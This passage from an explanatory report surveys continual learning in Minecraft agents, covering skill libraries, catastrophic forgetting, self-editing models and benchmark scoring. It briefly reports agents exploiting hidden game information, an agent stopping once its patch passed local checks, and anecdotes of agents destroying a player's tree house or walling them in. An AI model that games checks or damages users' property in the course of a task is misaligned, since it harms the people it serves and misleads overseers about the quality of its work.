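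Voyager then checks its work with a separate call to GPT-4, which acts as a critic. The critic receives the task and the agent's new state, judges whether the agent has succeeded, and suggests a correction if it hasn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on and may try the task again later. If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the function, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The harness stores the function under that embedding.

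If the curriculum later includes crafting a stone hoe, for example, the search should find the shovel function because the two descriptions are similar. GPT-4 can then call that function or copy its routine for getting sticks. Voyager builds new skills on old ones by storing functions that call other stored functions and can do more than any of them alone.

The critic sometimes made mistakes. It once didn't recognize spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. This kind of mistake only wastes time, but approving a failed attempt would add a faulty program to the library, where later programs could call it. GPT-4 also got facts about the game wrong. It proposed a copper sword, which the game didn't have at the time, and tended to use cobblestone as fuel.

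### Voyager's comparisons and ablations

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general-purpose agent designs, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the others, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made its first iron tool after 21 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, the best of the others, took 135. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool. Voyager made a diamond tool in one run out of three.

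In the most quoted result, Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, in 6 rounds instead of 92. That figure comes from three runs of each system, and AutoGPT's results varied greatly.

Voyager's scores are low by the standards of 2026, but its ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, are still useful. Voyager found 93% fewer items with a random curriculum, because many tasks are impossible out of order, and 73% fewer without the self-check. It found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Without the skill library, it started well but tended to level off.

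Wang and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on continual learning. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't met before. The table gives the average number of rounds in successful attempts and, in brackets, how many of three attempts succeeded within 50 rounds.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
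|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

AutoGPT completed none of these tasks without the skill library, so the stored skills carried over to a new world and even to a different agent. But Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it, so most of Voyager's ability came from GPT-4 and the repair loop. The library mainly saved time, cutting the average from about 30 rounds to 19.

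A library can also raise a score without any learning by the agent. In 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues, in *ODYSSEY*, supplied a Minecraft agent with 223 ready-made skills. The one for mining a diamond checks whether the agent has an iron pickaxe and, if not, first runs the skill for making one. They also trained the underlying model, Llama 3, on more than 390,000 questions and answers from a Minecraft wiki. In 120 attempts, the library obtained a diamond every time within 15 minutes. This is a much better result than Voyager's but says less about learning, because Voyager wrote its own programs. (So did the Gemini agents that beat Minecraft in 2026, which wrote helper functions as they played.)

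### Skills and guardrails from experience

Voyager's library held only programs that had worked. *Steve-Evolving* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a Minecraft agent that also stores lessons from its failures. An LLM makes the plan, and a separate trained network, STEVE-1, turns each step into mouse and keyboard actions. The weights of both stay fixed.

After each step, the software records what the agent tried, the state of the game before and after, and a diagnosis. It has 13 kinds of check, such as whether an item has reached the inventory, and 11 named causes of failure, such as getting stuck. It also detects when the agent keeps moving around one spot without collecting anything.

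The system turns a series of successful steps into a skill, which lists the conditions it needs, the steps and a test of success. It turns repeated failures into a guardrail, which describes the situation where it applies, the action to avoid and what would go wrong. Before making a plan, the system looks for stored knowledge that fits the current situation and adds it to the LLM's input.

A later version of the paper, which renames the system MineEvolve and calls the guardrails "remedies", describes an agent that keeps walking towards a tree although a block of earth is in the way. The record shows little movement and no new wood, so the system writes a remedy, which is to clear the block or find another route. The LLM then changes the rest of its plan accordingly. Its instructions forbid generic advice such as "be careful".

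Xie and colleagues tested the system on 70 survival-mode tasks, from gathering wood to making diamond tools. The agent normally started each task with nothing. With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, it succeeded 53.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for Optimus-1 and 42.7% for Jarvis-1, two earlier agents that look up records of past play. The new system completed nearly all the wooden and stone tasks, 57% of the iron ones and only 16% of the diamond ones, while human players completed them all. On diamond tasks, it ranged from about six percentage points ahead of Optimus-1 to slightly behind it, depending on the LLM.

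Changing the LLM made little difference to the overall score, which ranged from 48% with GLM-4.7 to 55% with GPT-5.5 across the two versions of the paper. STEVE-1 carried out the plans in every case, which suggests that the system's ability to carry out plans limited it more than its ability to make them.

The ablations, which used Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner, suggest that the agent learned more from failures than from successes. The full system completed 55.4% of iron tasks and 17.1% of diamond tasks. Without new skills, those scores fell to 52.4% and 14.6%. Without guardrails, they fell to 45.4% and 10.1%. Guardrails probably helped more because the LLM's training data already covered how to make an iron pickaxe but not the ways STEVE-1 gets stuck.

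When Xie and colleagues hid all the stored knowledge from the LLM, it completed only 21.9% of iron tasks. This result probably overstates how much the knowledge helped. In the later version, an agent that started with an empty store completed 39.8% of iron tasks, perhaps because it could still react to failures during an attempt.

The later version also measures how much the agent improves with practice. The researchers let it play for 400 episodes and periodically froze the agent's store to test it on tasks it hadn't practised. Success on the four harder groups of tasks rose from 25.1% to 35.0%, with about two thirds of the improvement in the first 100 episodes. A system that stored written reflections on its play reached 29.6%. By the end, MineEvolve had 143 skills and 191 remedies, but it added only about 1,200 tokens of them to the input for a task.

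An experiment on diamond tasks is the best evidence that stored knowledge can support further learning. With no stored knowledge, the agent completed 2.9% of them. It completed 13.9% after practising only diamond tasks, 16.4% after the same amount of practice on only easier tasks, and 17.6% after a mixture of both. The differences between the kinds of practice are small and there were only seven diamond tasks, but the results suggest that learning about wood and iron helps the agent reach diamonds, which is the kind of transfer that the argument for continual learning depends on.

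Testing on new tasks matters because an agent with files can look up what it did last time. *KPHarness* (2026) describes software that surrounds a fixed policy and adapts to Minecraft. The policy alone completed 39 of 149 tasks. The final test repeats all 149, including tasks the software had adapted on, so the paper says it doesn't measure generalisation to unseen tasks.

Stored skills can also make an agent worse. In the long tasks of *Beyond Skill Evolution*, giving the standard agent skills from earlier runs lowered its average reward from 0.417 to 0.370. The agent opened a skill in only 20 of the 44 runs that the researchers could inspect, and the skills it opened could distract it. In a task on the database DuckDB, the agent followed a skill until its patch passed some local checks, then stopped improving the patch. A harness with a large library therefore needs a good way to show the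 agent when a skill applies and when it covers only part of the task.

### Catastrophic forgetting

An agent can learn by training on examples, which makes many small changes to weights throughout the network. Recall is then automatic, because the model uses its weights to produce every token. The new knowledge takes up no space in the context window, and the agent doesn't rely on a search that could miss the right file. But the same weights also store the model's existing knowledge and skills, so changing them can damage what was already there.

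A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. Both weights start at 0.

1. The first lesson is that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 10. Training raises both weights equally until *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, and the answer is right.
2. The second lesson is that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 0. Only *a* affects this answer, so training reduces *a* to 0 and leaves *b* at 5.
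3. The network now gets the second lesson right, but its answer to the first has dropped from 10 to 5.

The network could have learned both lessons, because the weights *a* = 0 and *b* = 10 satisfy them exactly. Training missed these weights because nothing in the second lesson penalised errors on the first. If the trainer had kept showing the network both examples, it would have found them. This remedy is called replay, and it requires the old data, which people who adapt someone else's model often don't have. *DYNA* (2026) lists another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.

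*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models, describes their forgetting as a gradual loss of particular abilities, which is harder to detect and measure than a sudden collapse.

But a series of small updates can still do great damage. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts one at a time, starting each round from the weights left by the previous one, and then asked it about the first nineteen. When the training for each fact repeated a single statement in two formats, the model answered only 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge, it answered 46% correctly. This grading was strict, so the gap between that 46% and the 91% achieved with the facts in the input somewhat overstates the real difference.

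How well the model remembered a fact depended almost entirely on how the researchers trained it on later facts. After training on ten later facts with varied examples, the model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. After training on ten later facts with repetitive examples, it correctly answered only 8% or 9%. O'Neill and colleagues point out that repetition also changed the model's weights more, so the variety of the examples may not fully explain the difference.

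Even when the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still rated a statement of that fact as more probable than it had before learning it. A median of 69% of the original increase remained. About two thirds of its wrong answers gave the fact it had learned most recently. These results suggest that some of the forgetting is a failure to retrieve information that is still in the weights, though nobody has shown that the model could recover it.

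### Recent methods for updating weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training material. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, typically a list of statements that follow from the passage. The software trains the model on the self-edit and then tests it on questions about the passage, without showing it the text again. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of self-edit that led to good answers.

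Before any update, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5%. Training on statements the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote statements that raised the score to 47.0%, slightly higher than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

However, the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways, it scored 49.4%. As in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, much of the benefit seems to come from presenting the same information in several forms. Adding reinforcement learning to the better prompt raised the score to 55.6%.

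SEAL could also take in 200 passages in one round of training, after which it scored 43.8%. But when Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL was not designed to prevent this. It is also slow to train, because evaluating each self-edit requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that improves the harness rather than the model's weights. In practice, both projects limit self-edits to training data and settings.

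*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a different kind of network, called Hope. In an ordinary LLM, the input changes with every token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Hope has a "continuum memory system" between these extremes, with parts that update at different rates. A fast part can adapt to something new while a slow part preserves what the model knew before.

Some of its tests vary the number of memory levels and measure how well the model uses information in a long input, such as a set of medical documents. Using information this way is easier than keeping a skill through months of other learning. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) imitates the memory levels without changing any weights. It keeps two stores of earlier prompts and answers, one for recent exchanges and one for frequent or important ones, so it belongs with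 the file-based methods.

Two papers from the second half of 2026 measure forgetting more directly. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the weights responsible for forgetting when a model trains on new text without any of its old data. Much of the damage was in the output embeddings (the numbers a model uses to score each token as a candidate for the next one) of tokens that the new text rarely contains. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of their eight settings (training in the eighth was unstable), and the models learned the new material no less well. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Combined with replay, the method removed 80% of the forgetting in a test that trained a Qwen model on Korean.

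The method helps most when the new text uses a narrow vocabulary. It has to be applied during training, because repairing the same embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

Developers often round a model's weights to a small set of values to save space. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents a method that moves each weight only within the range that rounds to the same value, so the model can learn while the file that the developer distributed stays identical. In a test with 1.4 billion weights, no bit of the file changed over four updates, but the model kept only 31% of its recall of the first task after learning three more. Each update also used up about a sixth of the weights' remaining room to move. At that rate, about 2% of the original room would be left after twenty updates.

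A model that learns for years must retain old knowledge and remain able to learn. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace failures of both kinds to how training on one token changes the model's predictions for others. Some updates conflict directly with old knowledge, while others weaken it gradually. Over longer periods, updates also change the network's internal structure so that later training has less effect, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A method could therefore work well for twenty updates but fail after a thousand because the model had stopped learning.

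### Whether stored text and code count as learning

Wang and colleagues call Voyager a lifelong learner, and it meets the definition of continual learning because it wrote new programs, used them in a new world and combined them into larger ones. Practice on some tasks also made MineEvolve better at tasks it hadn't practised. Storing skills in files has an advantage over storing them in weights, because adding a program doesn't damage the existing ones. *DYNA* avoids catastrophic forgetting in the same way, by storing new knowledge in a separate database.

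Zweiger and colleagues take the opposite view, calling LLMs "powerful but static" because the models have no mechanism for adapting their weights to new tasks or knowledge. They compare a self-edit to the notes a student makes before an exam, which are useful because the student learns from them. An agent like Voyager instead consults a stored library of skills during each task. Without the library, GPT-4 is no better at Minecraft than it was on the first day. O'Neill and colleagues likewise treat continual learning as a long-standing gap between LLMs and people, even though their model used a fact almost perfectly when the fact was in its input.

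Both answers are correct, because Voyager as a whole learned while GPT-4 did not. The argument therefore counts against the LLM alone, not against the system. We should count what the system can do with its files when judging whether it is generally intelligent, just as we would let an engineer use a computer.

Files may still allow the wrong kind of learning, or too little of it. Byrnes's objection that notes can't teach a model a concept it isn't equipped to understand also applies to files. Voyager and MineEvolve provide little evidence on this, because the LLMs in both systems had already been trained on text about Minecraft. They mostly stored ways to carry out familiar plans with an awkward set of controls. Agents that keep notes on unfamiliar games provide a better test.

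An agent could also store what it learns in files for the short term and in its weights for the long term. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that an agent could finish a task, write training examples from what happened and update its own weights. O'Neill and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They gave one copy of a model a fact in its input and trained another copy, without the fact, to match the first copy's predictions. After twenty facts, the best version correctly answered 31% of the questions about earlier ones. That isn't nearly reliable enough for skills that depend on one another. If a model retained each skill independently with a probability of 46%, the best figure in that study, and a new skill needed three old ones, all three would be available only about one time in ten.

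## What a survival world demands and how it is scored

The steps of a survival game depend on one another, as do an agent's skills. Suppose an agent gets one try at each of the thirteen steps from starting empty-handed to defeating the dragon, and succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Its chance of completing all thirteen is 0.9¹³, or about 25%. To finish nine runs out of ten, it would have to succeed at each step more than 99% of the time.

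Good human players also reach later goals less often. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft for testing AI, in which death ends the game. Hafner recorded 100 games by five experts, who had the instructions and several hours of practice. They made a wooden pickaxe in every game, collected iron in 53, made an iron pickaxe in 26 and found a diamond in 12.

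### What retries change

Retries make a long chain much easier to finish, but how much depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If our agent can repeat a failed step once without losing anything, its success rate at each step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing rises to 88%. With two retries per step, it finishes about 99% of the time.

The table compares an agent that can keep retrying a failed step with one that starts over after every failure. The last two columns give the average number of step attempts the agent needs to complete all thirteen steps.

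| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing with no retries | Attempts, retrying on the spot | Attempts, restarting each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 14 | 29 |
| 70% | 1% | 19 | 341 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 26 | 16,382 |

Minecraft is somewhere between the last two columns. A player who dies may lose everything they were carrying, but their buildings, tunnels and anything they left in a chest remain. An agent that keeps spare tools at home can therefore make most of its restarts closer to retries on the spot.

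The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. An agent that believes something false about the game may keep failing the same way unless it changes its approach. Faldor and colleagues report that the dragon killed the Gemini agents 69 times before they beat it. Between attempts, the agents wrote down rules, such as never to wait on the platform where they arrived, so their eventual success is better evidence of learning from failure than of reliable play.

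In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents under the harsher rule, which resets the world and empties the agent's inventory after each death. Only the agent's memory could carry over. In three runs without lasting memory, GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 6.3 of the 10 milestones towards a diamond and 6.3 of the 24 towards the dragon. With a memory of stored screenshots, notes and reusable procedures, it completed all 10 diamond milestones and 16 of the 24 dragon milestones. In one run, the agent traced an earlier death in lava to a procedure that released the sneak key, and stopped using that procedure.

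### Hidden information and new maps

A player never sees the whole world. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the worlds researchers build for agents, describes this formally. The world has a state, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on that state and must choose its next action using everything it has observed so far. In Crafter, the player sees 63 of the map's 4,096 squares at a time, so it has to remember where the water is and which parts of the mountains it has already searched.

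Finding diamonds in Minecraft requires searching underground, but many LLM agents act through ready-made commands that do the search for them. When an agent calls the command to mine diamond ore, a routine looks through all the terrain the game has loaded, including blocks behind solid rock, picks a diamond ore block and takes the agent there.

To measure how much this helps, *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a version of Minecraft where commands can use only what the agent has seen or touched. It compares the same agents on the same ten maps with and without this restriction. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with the usual commands, but in only 32% to 40% with the restricted ones. The strongest model in the study reached one in 72% of runs with restricted commands, a lower rate than the mid-sized models achieved with commands that could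 see through rock.

The restricted agents could still see more than a person can. They saw in every direction at once, even in the dark, and could identify every visible block exactly. For two of the models, removing only the line-of-sight rule closed at least 93% of the gap in score, so almost all of the gap came from having to find things. Yi and colleagues note that Voyager's commands also had access to hidden terrain. Voyager's diamond tool is therefore evidence that it could plan and write code, but not that it could explore. The Gemini agents also read hidden information from the game about the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase.

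A new map for every game also prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising moves. Atari games, long the standard test for reinforcement learning, play out almost identically each time, so an agent can come close to memorising a winning sequence. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Craftax* that a method called Go-Explore solved the hardest of these games by returning to earlier positions and searching exhaustively from there, which works only if the game stays the same.

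Su and colleagues tested how much it helps an agent to know the map. They gave new agents the memory of an earlier agent that had explored the same world, and asked them to mine iron, gold or diamond. With the full memory, 11 of 12 agents succeeded, compared with 1 of 12 without it. Agents whose inherited memory stopped before the earlier agent had found the ore did no better than agents with none. The full memory helped because it showed where the ore was, which would be no use on a new map.

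But a new map doesn't change the rules, so what an LLM has read about Minecraft still applies. Craftax, Matthews and colleagues' harder successor to Crafter, also shuffles the effects of its coloured potions before every game. The player can't look up which colour is safe to drink, so it has to try them and remember the results. This is only a small part of the game, but it tests whether the player can learn something it couldn't have known beforehand.

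### Competing needs, lasting consequences and self-chosen goals

Crafter's player has levels of food, water and rest that fall over time, and loses health when any of them reaches zero. Sleep restores rest, but zombies attack at night, so the player has to find a cave or wall itself in before sleeping. Looking for iron uses up food and water. Hafner wanted survival to take effort because in many earlier test games a player could survive by doing nothing, so an agent left to set its own objectives could choose trivial ones.

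Staying alive can also conflict with making progress. In early versions of Craftax, every achievement was worth one point, and the agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died soon after entering. Matthews and colleagues therefore made the harder achievements worth more. How cautious an agent becomes thus depends partly on how many points the designer assigns to each achievement.

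Some decisions matter only much later. A sapling in Crafter takes hundreds of steps to produce food, and the player has to protect it in the meantime. The experts planted a sapling in 24 of their 100 games but ate the plant in only 8. A player who leaves the plant undefended gets no immediate sign that this was a mistake, so it is hard for a learning algorithm to work out what went wrong.

The dragon task names only the final goal, so the player has to decide what to do first. Agents that learn from scratch find this very hard. Hafner tested two that received no reward from the game and explored from a kind of built-in curiosity. They scored 2.0% and 2.1%, barely more than the 1.6% for random actions. Choosing subgoals is partly a test of recall for an LLM that has read Minecraft guides.

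### Crafter's score

Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Hafner combines them into one score:

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocked achievement i at least once. The formula averages the logarithms of the success rates and then reverses the logarithm, which gives a geometric mean. Adding 1 to each rate prevents a single zero from reducing the whole score to zero.

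An agent that unlocks each achievement in 10% of its games scores 10. An agent that always unlocks the same two achievements and no others scores 101^(2/22) − 1, or about 0.5, even though the two agents unlock almost the same number per game on average (2.2 and 2). The formula strongly favours breadth because Hafner thought that finding a diamond in 1% of games instead of none was a real advance, while collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% was not. The first improvement adds about thirteen times as much to the average logarithm as the second.

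The score can also hide large differences between agents. An agent that always unlocks eleven achievements and never the other eleven scores about 9, nearly the same as one that unlocks each achievement a tenth of the time. The second agent can sometimes get a diamond, while the first may never get past stone tools. Hafner also published the individual success rates, which are more informative than the overall score.

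The success rates cover every game in the agent's first million steps, including the early ones it plays badly. The score therefore depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes, so it is closer than most game scores to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency. The experts scored 50.5%, and the best trained agent in the 2021 paper scored 10.0%. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because their hours of practice didn't count.

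The limit of a million steps matters a lot. Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster and gave a standard reinforcement learning algorithm a billion steps. The algorithm reached 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes on one graphics processor. At the speed the researchers played, a billion steps would take more than six years of nonstop play. Crafter is nearly solved with a billion steps, but that result is very little evidence of an ability to learn quickly.

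Craftax adds eight floors, including dungeons and caves, and has 19 kinds of creature instead of three. Its 65 achievements are worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 226. One of its designers, who knew the rules thoroughly and could pause to think before every move, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single game. The algorithms that Matthews and colleagues tested in 2024 learned most of the basic achievements in a billion steps but made no progress on the harder ones. The best of them barely improved when trained for ten billion steps.

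### MineDojo and Minecraft Universe

Crafter measures a fixed list of achievements in one small game. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to cover much more of what players do in full Minecraft. Their benchmark, *MineDojo*, has 1,581 tasks that a program can check from the state of the game, in four groups: survival, harvesting, combat and the technology tree. They generated most of the variety by filling in templates. For instance, the agent might have to harvest wool when it already has shears and a sheep is nearby, or start with nothing and find both. The survival group has only two versions, in which the agent starts either with nothing or with a weapon and food.

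Another 1,560 tasks are creative, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. People wrote 216 of them, 1,042 came from YouTube tutorials, and GPT-3 generated the other 302. No simple program can recognise a haunted house, so Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP on YouTube clips and their subtitles. It scores how well 16 frames of play match the task description. On four simple tasks, including digging a hole and finding an ocean, its judgements agreed almost perfectly with people's.

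MineDojo's one further task is to kill the Ender Dragon after starting in a new world with bare hands. Fan and colleagues thought this might take an ordinary player many days, and called it one of their "moonshot goals". The Gemini agents did it four years later, helped by their retries and access to hidden information.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, found problems with MineDojo's list. Some creative tasks repeat each other, such as two that ask for a Nether portal in slightly different words. They judged many others impossible, such as a life-sized replica of "your house", which an agent doesn't have. (They include a working calculator made of redstone, the game's wiring, but players have built those.)

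The Minecraft Universe benchmark contains 3,452 atomic tasks, each defined only by its goal, so "mine stone" is one task regardless of the weather or the pickaxe. GPT-4o generates the starting conditions for each attempt and checks that the task is possible, and then the software tests the setup in the game. Researchers can also join tasks with "and" or "or", or add conditions. For example, a combined task might be to mine wood or grass with bare hands and then make sticks.

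A small change in the starting conditions can reveal that an agent hasn't really learned a task. GROOT, a trained policy, averaged 0.85 out of 1 for its progress at going to sleep when the bed stood in front of it on an empty plain. When it started inside a furnished house with the bed, it scored 0.50. In some attempts it clicked on a chest or walked out of the house.

A model that can interpret images grades each attempt from one frame in every thirty, rating the agent on six qualities: progress, control of its actions, use of materials, efficiency, noticing its own mistakes, and creativity. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement with human ratings, but this covers only judgments of which of two attempts was better, and only pairs where an expert had preferred one. The figure is an average across the six qualities of the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications.

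When the grader rated a single attempt, its correlation with the experts ranged from 0.63 for creativity to 0.78 for progress, where 1 would be perfect. The experts' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.69 for creativity and 0.83 for progress, so the grader agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The grader was also much better than MineCLIP at choosing which attempt had made more progress, with an F1 score of 84.0 compared with 34.6 across five kinds of task.

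The atomic tasks measure the breadth of an agent's skills but leave out most of the dependence between steps. For example, an agent asked to mine diamonds may start with an iron pickaxe and diamond ore nearby. Su and colleagues took their milestones from a later version of the benchmark that restores the whole chain of steps.

### Partial credit and deaths

A long chain is hard to score, because an agent that never finds iron has no chance to show whether it could fight a dragon. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents in two ways. One is a continuous run of up to ten hours, from empty hands to the dragon, with 76 checkpoints. The other is a set of eight separate stages with prepared starting positions. One stage, for example, provides equipment and a working Nether portal, and the agent has to collect blaze rods and ender pearls and come back. A program reads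 the game's state to see which checkpoints the agent has passed, and the score is the percentage passed.

In LiveCraft's main setting, the agent receives screenshots, uses a keyboard and mouse, and has to choose its actions while the game keeps running. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 30.3 out of 100 on the stages and 32.9 on the continuous run.

Deaths do not reduce the LiveCraft score, although a run ends after 50 of them, or 200 in the continuous run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash died 27 times per stage on average and still scored 27.7, while Claude Opus 5.5 died fewer than nine times and scored only slightly more. GPT-6 Astra died about three times per stage and scored 11.5. A high score is therefore very weak evidence that an agent can stay alive. LiveCraft reports deaths separately, and those figures are a more direct measure of survival. It also ran each agent only once on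 each task, on a fixed map, so differences of a few points could easily be luck.

Yi and colleagues reward speed as well as progress. Their 22 milestones towards the dragon's portal are worth between 10 and 300 points, and at each moment the agent gets credit for the most valuable one it has reached. The final score is the average of this credit over an hour of game time, divided by 300. An agent can therefore score much higher than another that finishes at the same milestone if it gets there sooner. The game pauses while a model computes its next action, so that slow models are not penalised for computing time.

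### The case for testing agents this way

Li and colleagues note that testing agents in the real world is often too expensive or dangerous, and that real events can't be repeated. Researchers can restart a game from the same position a thousand times without causing real damage. Hafner argued that a single survival world can test exploration, memory and long-term planning together, so a method that does well in it should have a good chance of working elsewhere. That is plausible, but in his paper he didn't test whether Crafter scores predict performance outside the game.

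Fan and colleagues argued that generally capable agents will need a world with an endless variety of goals, a large store of existing knowledge, and a design flexible enough to use that knowledge. Minecraft supplies the first two, because it has no fixed objective and its players had already produced the 730,000 videos, nearly 7,000 wiki pages and 340,000 Reddit posts that MineDojo collected.

One writer on an AI forum went further, suggesting that multiplayer Minecraft may already be complex enough to give rise to AGI, despite its crude appearance. An agent could grow up there among people who talk to it and learn language roughly as a child does. Another writer replied that a world can be complex enough in principle without being of much practical use. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is also complex enough, but nobody knows how to get an intelligent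 agent out of it. Human text already contains the concepts people have developed for thinking, so training on text is a far easier way to begin.

The second writer has the stronger argument so far. Either way, a world that could produce AGI isn't necessarily a good test for it, because the same world can contain tasks that require much less. Killing the dragon seems to be one of them, unless one already counts Gemini 4 Argon as AGI.

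Forum writers have also proposed Minecraft as a test of whether an agent respects what people want, since a capable agent can still be a terrible companion. Chess can't test this because the only goal is to win. In some early Minecraft cases, a player asked for wood and the agent chopped down the player's tree house, or a player asked for protection and the agent walled them in.

The proposed experiment would train an agent on goals that require no understanding of people, such as filling a chest with gold. The agent would also get some general training in good behaviour, with no examples from Minecraft. It would then join a server with human players, and the researchers would check whether the players still enjoyed the game. If the agent understood that a tree house isn't a supply of wood, its training in good behaviour would have carried over to a new setting.

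Others in the discussion raised several difficulties:

- Many agents call a command that fetches wood from anywhere, without looking at what they are cutting down. The tree house may have been a victim of the interface, much as the hidden ores were in EviCraft.
- LLMs know that Minecraft is a game, and some players enjoy a bit of mischief.
- The models have read about good and bad behaviour in Minecraft, so it isn't a completely new setting for them.

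A pass is less impressive when the model has already read about the game, but a failure is more worrying, because a model that wrecks people's houses there would probably do no better somewhere unfamiliar. None of the benchmarks above would detect this damage, since a checkpoint for collecting wood also counts wood taken from someone's house.

### Whether people would pass

A more basic objection is that people are bad at survival too. Someone alone in the wilderness, without tools or anything learned from other people, would probably not last long. A forum writer who made this point argued that people seem so capable because civilisation compensates for their weaknesses. People have had thousands of years to develop tools and institutions that suit them, while developers have had only a few years to do this for LLM agents. An agent that fails to survive may therefore be poorly equipped rather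 than lacking in general intelligence.

Another writer replied that small groups of people do live in the wild without modern civilisation. This writer added that people have built power plants without LLMs, but LLMs could not build one without people, even with robots to do the physical work. The objector accepted that people are somewhat more general. But he expected a group of LLMs to fail to build a power plant because of problems that better tools could largely fix, such as poor vision and repeating the same useless action.

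Both writers have a point, but the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Groups who live in the wild rely on knowledge their ancestors gathered over generations, and the people who built the power plants did too. A fair test should therefore let an agent use inherited knowledge, as MineDojo's designers intended.

However, an agent with enough inherited knowledge may need to learn very little. *MineExplorer* (2026), another benchmark, criticises existing Minecraft tests for relying on game-specific knowledge, which separates them from the real world. Hafner had a similar worry about NetHack, a difficult dungeon game in which players need to know a huge number of facts about items. He designed Crafter with simple rules and varied worlds instead.

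A test could let an agent start with everything it had read about survival, as a person would, and still require it to learn by changing some of the rules, as Craftax does with its potions. The agent would then have to discover which parts of its knowledge no longer applied.

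## Agents that learn Minecraft from video and play

LLMs get most of their knowledge of Minecraft from text. An agent can also learn the game by watching people play it, or by playing it with no prior knowledge. Such agents are the best evidence on whether a capable player has to start from a language model.

### Video PreTraining

The web has hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft video, but a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, got around this at OpenAI in four steps:

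1. Contractors played the game while software recorded the screen and their inputs. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at a stretch of video and infers which keys the player pressed and how the mouse moved.
2. They found about 270,000 hours of video on the web and kept the 70,000 hours that showed survival mode without logos or other overlays. The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame with an action.
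3. They trained a policy with half a billion weights to predict each action from the video up to that point. This kind of imitation, called behavioural cloning, took nine days on 720 graphics processors.
4. They trained a smaller version of the policy on videos of people starting a new world, and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The first step needs relatively few recordings because the inverse dynamics model's input includes the frames after each action. If a block cracks and disappears, the player was holding down the attack button. A policy receives only past frames, so it has to infer what the player is trying to do. The inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times as data-efficient as a policy trained on the same recordings, and it inferred 90.6% of key presses correctly.

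After learning to imitate ordinary play, the agent made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It then practised through reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million games, or some 22 years of continuous play. After this training, it made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute games, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively. The agent was the first AI system to make diamond tools.

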